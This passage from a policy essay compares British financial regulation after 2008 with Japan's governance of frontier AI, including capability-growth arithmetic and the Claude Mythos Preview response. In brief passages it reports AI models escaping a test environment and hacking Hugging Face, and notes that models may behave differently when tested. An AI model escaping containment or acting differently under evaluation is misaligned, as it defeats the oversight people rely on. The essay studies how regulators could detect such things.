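- **Ethics.** It can encourage an ethical culture, but it also makes firms treat compliance as one more risk to manage, which discourages such a culture.
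- **Trust.** It can build trust between firms and regulators, but it works only if they already trust each other.

The paradox about enforcement fits the FSA's record best. In 2010 Black compared how the FSA treated large banks with how it treated firms that sold financial products to the public. In 2006 the FSA had begun a campaign based on the principle that firms must treat customers fairly. It set six outcomes and required firms to show they were achieving them at every stage, from designing a product to dealing with customers after the sale. Firms also had to send "mystery shoppers" to test their own sales staff.

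This was intrusive supervision based almost entirely on one principle. The FSA used nothing like it to check whether large banks were sound. Black therefore suggests that the FSA's problem was arguably that it was "not principles based enough". She attributes the difference partly to politics. Ordinary customers vote, and Britain had a long history of mis-selling scandals. Investment banks could move their business abroad, and politicians were anxious to keep them in London.

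Turner reached a similar view of the politics, telling MPs that politicians had never pressed the FSA to look harder at how banks made their money. The pressure was instead, "Can you not make your regulation a bit more light touch?" The Turner Review, which the FSA published in March 2009, traced the regulator's approach to the beliefs that markets generally correct themselves and that senior managers are the right people to manage a bank's risks. It also criticised the FSA for concentrating on individual firms' systems and procedures at the expense of their business models and the stability of the whole financial system.

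The evidence supports Black and Turner's main point. The FSA applied the same eleven principles to sales staff, whom it checked closely, and to large banks, which it largely trusted, so the principles alone cannot explain the failure. The direct cause on the regulator's side was weak supervision, and political pressure helps explain why the FSA kept it weak.

But the principles probably made it easier for the FSA to give way. To enforce a duty to keep "adequate" resources, a supervisor had to decide that a profitable bank had too little, then defend that judgement against the bank's directors and perhaps against ministers. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, said in 2009 that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". It also works badly when supervisors expect no support for saying no to a bank. A simple limit on leverage or short-term borrowing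 would have given supervisors a reason to refuse that did not rest on their own judgement. Someone would still have had to act on what the supervisors found, as the experience of Washington Mutual's examiners showed.

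## Financial regulation after 2008 and what carries over to AI

Britain kept its eleven Principles for Businesses after the 2008 crisis, and in 2023 the regulator added a twelfth. Britain and other countries also introduced closer supervision, fixed numerical limits and personal responsibility for executives. Each of these measures addressed a particular failure from before 2008, but the evidence that they work is much stronger for some than for others.

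### Closer supervision

Before the crisis, the FSA's supervisors checked a bank's procedures and left its strategy to its managers. In March 2009 Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, said supervisors would now make "judgments on the judgments of senior management" and act if they expected a decision to cause harm. According to the speech extracts in Katten's *FSA Chief Executive Signals Regulatory Sea Change* (2009), he planned to hire 280 more specialists and supervisors by the end of the year, raising supervisory capacity by 30%. To find out how firms treated customers, he preferred mystery shopping and branch visits to managers' reports.

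Sants called this "outcomes-focused regulation", because firms would answer for the results of their decisions. He still wanted prescriptive rules in some areas, such as bank capital. He also wanted firms to fear enforcement, and said that "people should be very frightened of the FSA."

The FSA did not last long enough for anyone to judge the new style properly. In January 2012 Andrew Tyrie, chair of the Treasury Committee, said that many people had described the FSA to MPs as bureaucratic and "dominated by a box-ticking culture" (MoneySavingExpert, 2012). In 2013 the government replaced the FSA with two bodies, so that one regulator no longer had to divide its attention between sales practices and bank soundness. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and markets.

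### Fixed limits and official stress tests

Basel II had let large banks use their own models to work out how much capital they needed, and it set no minimum for liquid assets. Its successor, Basel III, which regulators agreed in 2010, added a simple limit for each problem:

core capital ÷ total exposures ≥ 3%

liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows in a 30-day crisis ≥ 100%

Core capital is mainly shareholders' money. Total exposures are roughly everything the bank has at stake, with no adjustment for risk. A bank that held only the £100 of mortgages in the earlier example needed £1.20 of capital if its own model gave a low estimate of risk. The first limit raises that to £3, whatever the model's result. For the second limit, regulators set the assumption about how much money depositors and lenders would withdraw in a crisis.

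Some evidence from the 2008 financial crisis supports limits of this kind. In *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis*, Cristie Ford (2010) cites a study by Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz, who found that banks did better in countries with stricter capital rules and more independent supervisors.

In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank in California lost $42 billion of deposits in one day. The United States had exempted banks like it from the liquidity limit, which the Federal Reserve later estimated it would have failed to meet. Credit Suisse, by contrast, met its capital and liquidity requirements four days before its emergency sale to UBS the same month, according to the Swiss authorities who arranged the sale.

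Stress tests address a different weakness, that a bank may prepare only for the crises it finds plausible. The supervisor invents a severe recession, and each large bank must show that it would still have enough capital at the end. In 2009 US regulators tested the 19 largest banks and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. The Bank of England began regular tests in 2014, and in 2016 RBS failed one and had to strengthen its capital. These tests find weaknesses, but only those the chosen scenario exposes. In the years before Silicon Valley Bank failed, the main US scenarios assumed falling interest rates, but rising rates ruined the bank.

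### Canada's cap on leverage

Before the crisis, Canada's bank supervisor relied largely on principles but normally capped a bank's assets at 20 times its capital, far below the 33 times that Bear Stearns had reached. No Canadian bank failed in 2008 or needed capital from the government.

Ford reports that many people credit the cap with saving Canada's banks, but she also cites two International Monetary Fund economists, Lev Ratnovski and Rocco Huang, who found that the banks survived mainly because they raised more of their money from ordinary savers with insured deposits. House prices were also steadier in Canada, and lenders tended to keep the mortgages they made. The Canadian case therefore shows that a principles-led supervisor can enforce a fixed cap, but it doesn't show that the cap saved the banks.

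Ford calls a limit like this a "prophylactic" rule, meaning a clear and deliberately too broad rule that protects something important until someone finds a better method. She compares it with the duty of US police to read suspects their rights. She also warns against reading too much into 2008, when rigid capital limits outperformed flexible ones that hardly anyone was supervising. A flexible regime with good supervision might have done as well.

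### Making executives answer for their decisions

Regulators found it hard to punish senior bankers after the crisis, partly because committees had made many of the decisions. The law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn recounts that a parliamentary commission complained in 2013 that executives sheltered behind an "accountability firewall".

The Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, requires each bank to record which senior manager is responsible for which part of the business. Regulators approve these managers in advance and can fine those who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. Under the accompanying Certification Regime, banks themselves check every year that less senior staff who could cause serious harm are fit for their jobs.

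In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. The PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 in 2023 for failing to check properly that the bank's main supplier was ready. Cases like this have been rare.

Much of the evidence for the regime comes from people with an interest in the answer. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) drew on a survey of 140 PRA-regulated firms. About 95% reported a good effect on individual behaviour, according to DLA Piper's *PRA evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime*. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, puts the number of firms at 120, less than a tenth of the industry. According to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*, the trade association UK Finance surveyed 60 senior managers and found more caution about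 risk, but less sign of change among other staff.

In *Reforming Bank Culture*, the academic lawyer Hickman (2023) judged the regime sound in principle but disappointing in practice. Nearly two years later, Hickman (2024) credited it with making senior managers more responsible, although the debate about enforcement continued. The regime has probably changed how executives behave, but nobody has shown that it makes bank failures less likely.

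### Payment protection insurance

Payment protection insurance (PPI) covers loan repayments if the borrower falls ill or loses their job. British firms sold at least 45 million policies between 1990 and 2010 and collected £44 billion in premiums (Thomas, 2016, *The impact of PPI mis-selling on the Financial Ombudsman Service*). Many buyers could never have made a successful claim because of exclusions in their policies. Some salespeople told borrowers that the insurance was compulsory, and some earned six times as much commission on a loan if they sold PPI with it.

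One common type of loan insurance charged the whole premium at the start and added it to the loan. Suppose a borrower paid £1,000 for five years of cover and repaid the loan after one year. A proportionate refund would have been £800, but many policies paid back less.

The authorities were slow to stop these sales:

- In 1997 and 1998 an insurance ombudsman and the consumer magazine *Which?* warned about hidden exclusions.
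- In January 2005 the FSA took over the regulation of insurance sales. Firms had already sold two thirds of the policies.
- In September 2005 the charity Citizens Advice made a formal complaint about the whole market. The FSA found poor selling practices that November and went on to take action against 24 firms.
- In July 2008 the chairman of the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' complaints, told the FSA that handling them one by one was the wrong way to deal with a "systemic problem".
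- In May 2009 the FSA asked firms to stop selling the type with a single premium.
- In August 2010 the FSA set out how firms should reassess past sales and compensate customers.

The banks took the FSA to court over the last of these steps. The FSA's detailed rules required a written summary of each policy but did not always require a salesperson to explain the refund terms aloud. The FSA said that omitting this explanation could still breach the principles on fair treatment and clear communication. The British Bankers Association argued that the detailed rules already settled what those principles required.

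Mr Justice Ouseley (2011) rejected the argument in *British Bankers Association v The Financial Services Authority*. He described the principles as "the ever present substrata to which the specific rules are added". A firm could therefore owe redress for breaking a principle even if it had followed every detailed rule on the same subject. The FSA had pointed out that no specific insurance rule banned selling PPI to someone who could never claim on it, and the principles filled that gap.

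The ruling had limits. The FSA accepted that a principle could add to a rule but not contradict it. Customers still could not sue over a breach of principle alone, so they had to complain to the firm and then to the ombudsman, who decides what is "fair and reasonable". Ouseley also thought few cases might depend on a principle alone.

Fountain Court's *FSA wins landmark judicial review on PPI mis-selling* (2011) put the estimated cost to the banks at £1.1 billion to £3.2 billion. The FCA's *Monthly PPI refunds and compensation* shows that firms had paid £38.3 billion by December 2019, about 12 times the higher figure. The FCA counted more than 32.4 million complaints.

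So a regulator can enforce a binding goal even when a whole industry opposes it. But the court ruled about 14 years after the first warnings. In fairness to the FSA, it had no power over insurance sales for roughly half of that time. Still, firms sold some 15 million policies after it took over, while its principles were in force.

### The Consumer Duty

The Consumer Duty, the twelfth principle, has been in force since July 2023 and requires firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Under the older principles, a firm with a poor product could defend itself by pointing to its disclosures. Now it must also be able to show that the price is fair and that customers understand the product and get proper support, and it must collect evidence of the results.

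There is little evidence so far on whether the Consumer Duty works. In 2023 the FCA used it to make banks with the lowest savings rates justify them. Savings rates then rose, but the Bank of England was raising its own rate in the same period, so it is unclear how much the Duty contributed. A better test would be whether the FCA stops the next bad product before firms have made millions of sales.

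### Britain loosens some of the rules

From 2025 the British government and its regulators began to relax several of these reforms, mainly to encourage growth.

| Reform | What has changed | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Capital limits | In December 2025 the Bank of England cut its benchmark for core capital across the banking system from about 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets | Minimum leverage and liquidity ratios |
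| Stress tests | The Bank runs its main test every two years instead of every year | The Bank still writes the scenario |
| Senior Managers Regime | Since April 2026 a temporary manager can stay in post while regulators consider an application that the firm has made within 12 weeks | Named managers still answer for their areas |
| Consumer Duty | In 2025 the FCA stopped expecting each board to appoint a "champion" for the Duty | The Duty itself |

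Further changes to the Senior Managers Regime need a new law. The government wants to remove the Certification Regime from statute and let firms appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator, without waiting for approval. HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026) reports that the bill for these changes entered Parliament on 19 May 2026 and had reached committee stage by the end of June. The bill also covers the ombudsman, whose discretion has long been in tension with the FCA's rules, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Financial Services and Markets Bill introduced in Parliament* (2026).

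There is a reasonable case for part of this. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that several firms said the annual certificate had become a formality, even though large firms had to carry out thousands of assessments. A minority of respondents warned that firms might appoint unsuitable people under internal pressure, and that regulators would know less about who was joining and leaving.

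The target of halving the regime's burden is harder to defend, because the government set it before regulators had worked out what would replace the requirements being removed. Politicians also pressed the FSA to regulate more lightly before 2008, and support for strict supervision seems to fade as memories of a crisis do.

### Japan's financial regulator

Japan's Financial Services Agency adopted 14 principles in April 2008, after discussing them with the industry. It wanted to combine rules with principles and to encourage firms to improve on their own initiative. The principles were closer to soft law than Britain's, because a penalty still needed a basis in statute.

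Lehman Brothers failed five months after the agency introduced its principles, but the crisis hardly tested them because Japanese banks had bought relatively few of the US mortgage investments that caused it. The agency also had strong legal powers to back the principles. It could inspect banks and order them to improve or suspend their business. The AI Promotion Act gives the government no such powers over AI developers.

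In 2017 the agency published voluntary principles on serving customers' interests. Firms could follow them or explain why they did not. Some banks and brokers went on selling complex bonds to customers who did not understand them, and in 2023 the agency issued improvement orders against a regional bank group near Tokyo and one of its partners. That year parliament made it a legal duty to act honestly and fairly with the customer's best interests in mind, effective November 2024. Japan thus started with voluntary goals and made an important one binding when some firms ignored it.

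### Why principles need a sceptical regulator

Ford defends principles-based regulation, but only with a strong regulator. Firms and regulators have to work out together what a broad term such as "adequate" means in practice. If the regulator is weak, firms will define the term to suit themselves and gradually allow more risk. She thinks this happened before 2008, when shared regulation became self-regulation.

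She draws four lessons about what a regulator needs:

1. **Enough staff.** The SEC's programme had seven people to oversee five of the largest investment banks.
2. **Reliable information.** Firms know more than regulators but have reasons to present the facts in their own favour, so a regulator needs powers to investigate and must use them.
3. **The skill to check that information independently.** A regulator that cannot challenge a bank's risk model has no real part in the discussion.
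4. **Scepticism and confidence.** Regulators who share the industry's outlook are likely to share its mistakes.

Ford wants a wider mix of people in regulation, including some whose standing does not depend on the firms they oversee. She would still include people from the industry, because their experience is valuable.

A critic could say this defence makes the case for principles impossible to refute, since anyone can blame a failure on poor supervision. If principles work only with many skilled, independent officials, and governments often fail to provide them, that is a weakness of principles too. Ford partly accepts this. She writes that nobody should design a system too complex for actual regulators to run, so she would use simple fixed limits where supervision is weak. She still expects principles to cope better with fast-changing markets over the long term.

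### AI has no leverage ratio

A leverage limit works because two figures from a bank's accounts roughly measure how large a loss the bank can absorb. Regulators have no comparable measure for frontier AI. They can count the computing power used in training, but DeepSeek showed that a developer can get a lot of capability from a modest amount.

Ford's argument for temporary, overly broad limits is still the best argument from financial regulation for a cap on computing power. A crude cap could serve until people learn to measure danger directly. But requiring a bank to hold too much capital only reduces its lending somewhat, while a cap on computing power could prevent very useful models and still miss a small, dangerous one. Fixed limits carry over more easily to a developer's conduct. For example, a law can set a deadline for reporting an incident or require a developer to give outside testers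 access to a model before release.

Banks can also learn from decades of defaults, and an ombudsman with tens of thousands of PPI complaints can see a pattern. AI companies could build a similar record of everyday harms such as bad financial advice, and a system of complaints and redress might work well for those harms. No such record exists for AI-assisted epidemics. Near misses such as the July 2026 escapes from test environments could begin a useful record, provided that developers have to report them.

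Stress tests partly carry over to AI. A state body such as Japan's AISI could choose the tests, so that developers don't choose their own. But it would risk missing an important scenario, as US regulators did when they left out rising interest rates, and it would have far less history to draw on.

### Supervisors and named managers carry over best

Only a few companies build frontier models, so a regulator could place a permanent team in each, which the FSA could never have done for all its firms. Even without an agreed measure of danger, such a team could read internal test results, attend the meeting where the company decides on a release, and ask why a safeguard has changed.

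Examining an AI company would be harder than examining a bank, because a model may behave differently when it is tested, while a loan file stays the same. Ford's fourth lesson is also more pressing for AI, because most of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them or may want to. A regulator would need some experts from other fields, such as computer security or public health.

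The Senior Managers Regime could carry over to AI with few changes. A law could require each developer to name the executives responsible for release decisions, protecting model weights and reporting incidents. To fine TSB's former executive, the PRA had to show that he had not taken reasonable steps, but it did not have to measure the risk of a banking crisis. An AI regulator could do the same after a leak or a skipped test. The British experience suggests keeping the list of names short and leaving out the yearly certificates.

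### Power over foreign developers

A foreign bank that wants to take deposits in Japan needs a Japanese licence, and it usually has staff and money there. In 2004 the Financial Services Agency found serious breaches of the law in Citibank's private banking business in Japan and ordered Citibank to close it, which Citibank did. An American AI developer, by contrast, can serve Japanese customers over the internet with few assets in the country. If a developer publishes a model's weights, people in Japan can run the model without dealing with the developer.

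A large market can change how a company's home country regulates it. For example, the EU's demand for group-wide supervision led to the SEC's programme for investment banks. The EU could probably influence the regulation of AI developers in the same way. Japan would find it harder alone, since a developer might withdraw a model from Japan to avoid sharing its test results. Japanese companies would then lose access to the model, while criminals abroad could still use it against them.

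### Time and irreversible harm

Money can often repair financial harm. PPI customers got compensation, though many years late, and the Treasury ended the run on Northern Rock by promising to guarantee deposits. Money could not undo all the harm of the 2008 crisis, because people lost jobs and homes in the recession that followed, but deaths from a biological attack could not be reversed at all. Enforcing a goal years later, as the FSA did with PPI, is therefore tolerable for biased credit scores or bad advice but nearly useless against catastrophic misuse.

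Financial regulators also change their rules slowly. Countries were still introducing the last parts of Basel III 15 years after regulators agreed on it. One of Britain's changes in 2026 is an automatic five-yearly review of the size thresholds that bring firms under stricter requirements. A frontier developer can release several generations of models in five years.

Yet supervisors can act quickly when they already have the power. The PRA can demand more capital from a single bank without waiting for a new law. An AI regulator would need similar standing powers to obtain information and delay a release, because there would be no time to create them after a sudden jump in capabilities.

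The PPI ruling suggests that the duties behind those powers should combine detailed rules with a binding general duty. Detailed rules will always miss some cases, as California's SB 53 missed the hack of Hugging Face, and the general duty can cover them.

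## Whether the regime notices jumps in capability

Supporters of agile governance say that Japan's short review cycles let the government catch changes that it would miss for years under a statute. Critics say that a government that learns of new capabilities from public releases learns too late, however often it revises its guidelines. Supporters want to shorten the time between learning of a capability and responding to it, while critics worry about the earlier period when a developer's own staff know what a model can do and the government does not.

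### How fast models have improved

ARC-AGI-3 is a test of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the puzzles and the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. The Japanese government revised its AI Basic Plan once between March and November.

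Scores like these can exaggerate a jump. A model that almost solves a puzzle may get the same mark as one that fails completely, so steady progress can look sudden once models start to succeed. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a small increase in a benchmark score can reflect a large one in capability, and that existing measures, unlike a thermometer, don't have units of constant size.

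METR, an American research non-profit (not to be confused with METI, the Japanese ministry), uses a measure that covers several years of progress. It pays skilled people to do a task, records how long they take, and then sees whether a model can do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve of roughly this form:

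chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and k controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's "time horizon", h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which models usually finish several times faster.

By October 2026, METR's data showed the time horizon doubling about every 129 days since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons are less certain, because a consistent error in the human times could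 shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have used more skilled people on its harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too.

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Experienced forecasters and the public made the largest errors, and AI experts did somewhat better. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a similar underestimate. It gave 24 hours as the most likely time horizon for the best model at the end of 2026, but METR's February measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 was already about half that. METR first estimated about 14.5 hours and later corrected the figure to about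 12, according to Metavert.

Todd found that company leaders had erred slightly in the other direction, overestimating progress. They have a commercial reason to sound optimistic, but they also see unreleased models. A ministry that schedules its reviews by outside forecasts will probably space them too far apart.

### How much changes between two reviews

If capability doubles every D months, and T months pass between reviews, then capability grows between reviews by a factor of

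2^(T/D).

If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it grows 2.8-fold in six months and 13-fold in fifteen. METR's doubling time of 129 days, about 4.2 months, gives slightly lower figures.

| Time between reviews | Growth if D is 4 months | Growth if D is 129 days | Range for 104 to 158 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.2 to 3.4 |
| 12 months | 8 | 7.1 | 5.0 to 11 |
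| 15 months | 13 | 12 | 7.4 to 21 |
| 18 months | 23 | 19 | 11 to 39 |

Japan plans to revise its Basic Plan about once a year, so models could finish tasks seven times as long by the next revision. In practice, the first two plans were only 203 days apart, which gives a threefold increase by the same calculation. About 18 months passed between parliament's vote on the AI Promotion Act and the government's outline of amendments, enough for a 19-fold increase. On these numbers, supporters are right that frequent revision makes a large difference.

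The same formula can include the delay that critics describe. If officials learn of a capability L months after it first appears inside a company, the growth they have missed by the end of a review cycle is 2^((T+L)/D). If L were three months, a figure chosen only for illustration, half-yearly reviews would leave a gap of 4.4-fold instead of 2.7-fold. Even daily reviews would leave a 1.6-fold gap, which only earlier access to information could reduce.

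### What the sum leaves out

Some doublings may be bigger steps than others, although the sum treats them all as equal. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises evenly with each multiple of human time. Tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

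METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The gap had widened over the summer. This is a good reason not to interpret a sevenfold longer time horizon as a sevenfold increase in what models can do at work.

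Hacking is a less reassuring case. A developer can check automatically whether a program has broken into a system, and so can train a model on millions of attempts. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The same is true of cyberattacks, but not of much laboratory biology. A single doubling time for "capability" will therefore understate the change in some dangerous fields and overstate it in others.

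The doubling time may be shrinking as AI takes over more of AI research. METR studied this inside Anthropic in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. The 129-day doubling time can't simply be halved, because METR used a different measure inside Anthropic and the 129 days already reflect some models from the faster period. But if the doubling time did fall to two months, capability would grow eightfold between half-yearly reviews.

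Measurement is also getting harder. METR warns that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few long tasks. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours as illegitimate. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most useful for AI research were becoming harder to measure as they grew. An official who waits for a reliable figure may get it only after a newer model is out.

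Above all, a smooth curve cannot show when a model crosses an important threshold. A model whose time horizon has only doubled may be the first that can find a serious flaw in a widely used browser without help, and Claude Mythos Preview was a jump of this kind.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April to July 2026

According to *今話題の Claude Mythos 騒動をまとめる* (坂本, 2026), Anthropic arrived at Mythos Preview while trying to make its Claude models more accurate, not to build a hacking tool. Because the model was so good at finding software flaws, the company limited access to selected organisations, mostly large technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure, through its Project Glasswing programme. It did this so that defenders could fix their software before attackers had a similar model.

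- **7 April:** Anthropic announced the model and Project Glasswing.
- **April:** Japan's national cyber office began talking to the US government and AI companies, including Anthropic, immediately after the announcement, according to PulseAugur's *Japan secures access to AI model Mythos for cyber defense*.
- **8 May:** METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its public measurements, along with its warning about figures above 16 hours.
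- **12 May:** The finance minister announced a task force of 36 members, including banks, the Bank of Japan, Anthropic and OpenAI, as reported in ThreatCluster's *Japan Launches Task Force Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats from Mythos Model*.
- **By 19 May:** The first meeting of ministries on AI-related cyber risks had adopted a package of measures, Project YATA-Shield, according to Sakamaki (2026), in *Japan issues cybersecurity measures in response to Mythos, frontier AI threats*.
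- **3 June:** The digital minister disclosed that the government had access to Mythos Preview. Some Japanese financial institutions had it too, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic's Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026).
- **By 21 June:** The government had published a draft of the second Basic Plan. It was written with models such as Mythos in mind, Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports.
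- **14 July:** The Cabinet adopted the plan.
- **28 July:** Anthropic published an attack that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found on HAWK, a method of signing digital documents.

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. The model found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, using 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. It was not yet in use, so the attack harmed no one.

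The HAWK attack also shows reviewers that access to a model does not reveal everything it can do. Japan had already had access to the model for at least 55 days when Anthropic published the result. YATA-Shield was about finding and patching flaws in software, whereas HAWK's weakness was in its mathematics. A single test around the time of release is therefore not enough.

### What YATA-Shield did

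The name YATA-Shield stands for "Yielding Advanced Threat Awareness with AI" and also refers to the Yata mirror, one of Japan's imperial treasures. A briefing from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*, divides the YATA-Shield package into two parts.

One part deals with the flaws themselves. It includes closer work with foreign agencies and large technology companies, warnings to software vendors, technical support from Japan's AISI, and the use of powerful AI to find and fix weaknesses. The other part deals with organisations that attackers might target. The government told infrastructure operators to install the most urgent patches quickly, use several layers of defence and prepare for a breach. Banks were to go first, and other industries would copy what worked. The government also set out to train staff and protect its own systems.

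These measures all apply to possible victims, vendors or the government itself, and none applies to the developer of a dangerous model. Leaving developers out made sense in April, since Anthropic was already restricting Mythos, but it means that YATA-Shield did not test whether Japan could influence a less careful developer.

ThaiCERT's *Japan's Financial Sector on Alert Over Mythos, Fears Advanced Vulnerability Discovery Capabilities* reports that some security experts thought the alarm was exaggerated. They pointed out that most attackers still use stolen passwords and trick people into opening things, and advised banks to strengthen ordinary defences. 坂本 agreed that the basic remedies had not changed, though companies had to apply them faster. If so, Japan's response would have been useful even if Mythos had been weaker than Anthropic believed. A government can justify acting on thin evidence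 when it should have taken the measures anyway, but delaying a valuable model on equally thin evidence would be much harder to defend.

### Which steps were fast

The national cyber office reacted almost at once. The finance ministry had a task force within 35 days of the announcement, and the government had a cross-ministry package within 42. It took 98 days to get a new Basic Plan through the Cabinet. This is quick for any government, and it supports the case for agile governance. The ministries did not wait for the annual review, and no statute prevented them from acting.

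Soft law deserves only part of the credit, because a government that imposed binding duties on developers could also have set up a task force in May. But soft law may have helped by keeping relations with Anthropic and OpenAI friendly enough for both to join it. Masaaki Taira, who leads the ruling party's work on cybersecurity, stressed in May that "we must involve Big Tech", according to Jiji Press' *Japan's Mythos Response "Must Involve Big Tech"* (2026).

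Getting access took longer. The government announced it 57 days after Anthropic announced Glasswing. In the meantime, the American companies that make much of Japan's software could look for flaws, while Japanese officials had to rely on what Anthropic and others told them.

Whether 57 days was too slow depends on how soon attackers would get a similar model. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well in cyber tests as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months. If the shorter lag also applied to Mythos, a freely available equivalent would have arrived between early August and early November 2026, two to five months after Japan got access. Daiwa Institute of Research (2026) wrote in July that an outside assessment had already rated a closed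 model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, no worse than Mythos at finding flaws and attacking systems, though OpenAI also limited access to approved users.

Japan's speed depended on Anthropic, a foreign company, choosing to disclose that the model existed, what it could do, who had it and that it could break HAWK. Anthropic also decided when Japan could use the model. Public testers could not have replaced Anthropic as a source. METR's first figure for the model came a month after the announcement, and in May METR had no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. METR says its published results should not be treated as a complete record, and that a test usually takes at least one or two weeks once it has a model.

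Anthropic had good reasons to announce Mythos, since defenders needed to know about it to patch their software. Another developer might prefer to keep a powerful model secret and use it to speed up its own research. In April, the Japanese system had no mechanism that would have alerted the government to such a model.

### What Japan's AISI can see

Japan's AISI is best placed to shorten the delay that worries critics. It publishes guidance for companies, collects information on AI models' cyber capabilities under YATA-Shield, and evaluates the models itself. The second Basic Plan from Japan's Cabinet Office also calls for the institute to be able to examine a model's guardrails and share information in a crisis. The government also wants a way to pass the institute's results to the ministries that can change rules, without which good testing would have little effect.

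The plan sets no staffing level or deadline for any of this. Useful targets would be easy to check, such as how many people can run an evaluation, how many frontier models they test in a year, and how long each result takes.

In October 2026 a Japanese national research institute for communications technology, the AI company Preferred Networks and the cloud provider Sakura Internet also announced a platform that will keep testing generative AI with difficult borderline questions, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す* (2026). They hope to have it running in the fiscal year that starts in April 2027. Even if it opens on the first day of that year, the time horizon would have grown about 2.5-fold since the announcement, at METR's rate. Japan's AISI also held its first joint technical workshop with its South Korean counterpart in October 2026, with 30 participants,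 according to 日本時事新聞. Sharing methods takes less work than inventing them separately, but it does not give either institute a model to test.

No Japanese law gives the institute a right to see a model before release, though the amendments outlined in November 2026 would give it a legal role. It depends on what companies offer, as does its much stronger British counterpart. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release and attracting top specialists for less than they could earn in industry. But the institute cannot compel a company to share a model, and according to the paper, its access has come under threat. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) likewise describes it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder.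 An institute that needs a company's permission to test its next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one.

The US institute also started from voluntary access, signing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to test major models before and after release. It has the advantage of being in the same country as most of the leading developers, but the Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of American testing. Japan can learn from both institutes through the international network all three belong to, but it then depends on two foreign governments as well as the companies.

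Testing before release may also be too late. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in October 2026 that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to oversee frontier systems, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*). A check just before release would have missed the models that escaped from OpenAI's test environment and hacked Hugging Face in July, because they had not reached the public.

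METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best recent example of outside access to a company's internal work, but it also shows how much a company can withhold from everyone else. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern. Officials in Tokyo can therefore read that progress inside Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, but cannot check why METR thinks so. To check, they would need confidential access of their own, and a company that fears leaks will be reluctant to offer it to many governments.

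### What would settle the dispute

Mythos cannot decide who is right, because Anthropic announced the danger itself. Better evidence would come from recording four dates for each dangerous capability:

1. when the developer first found signs of it;
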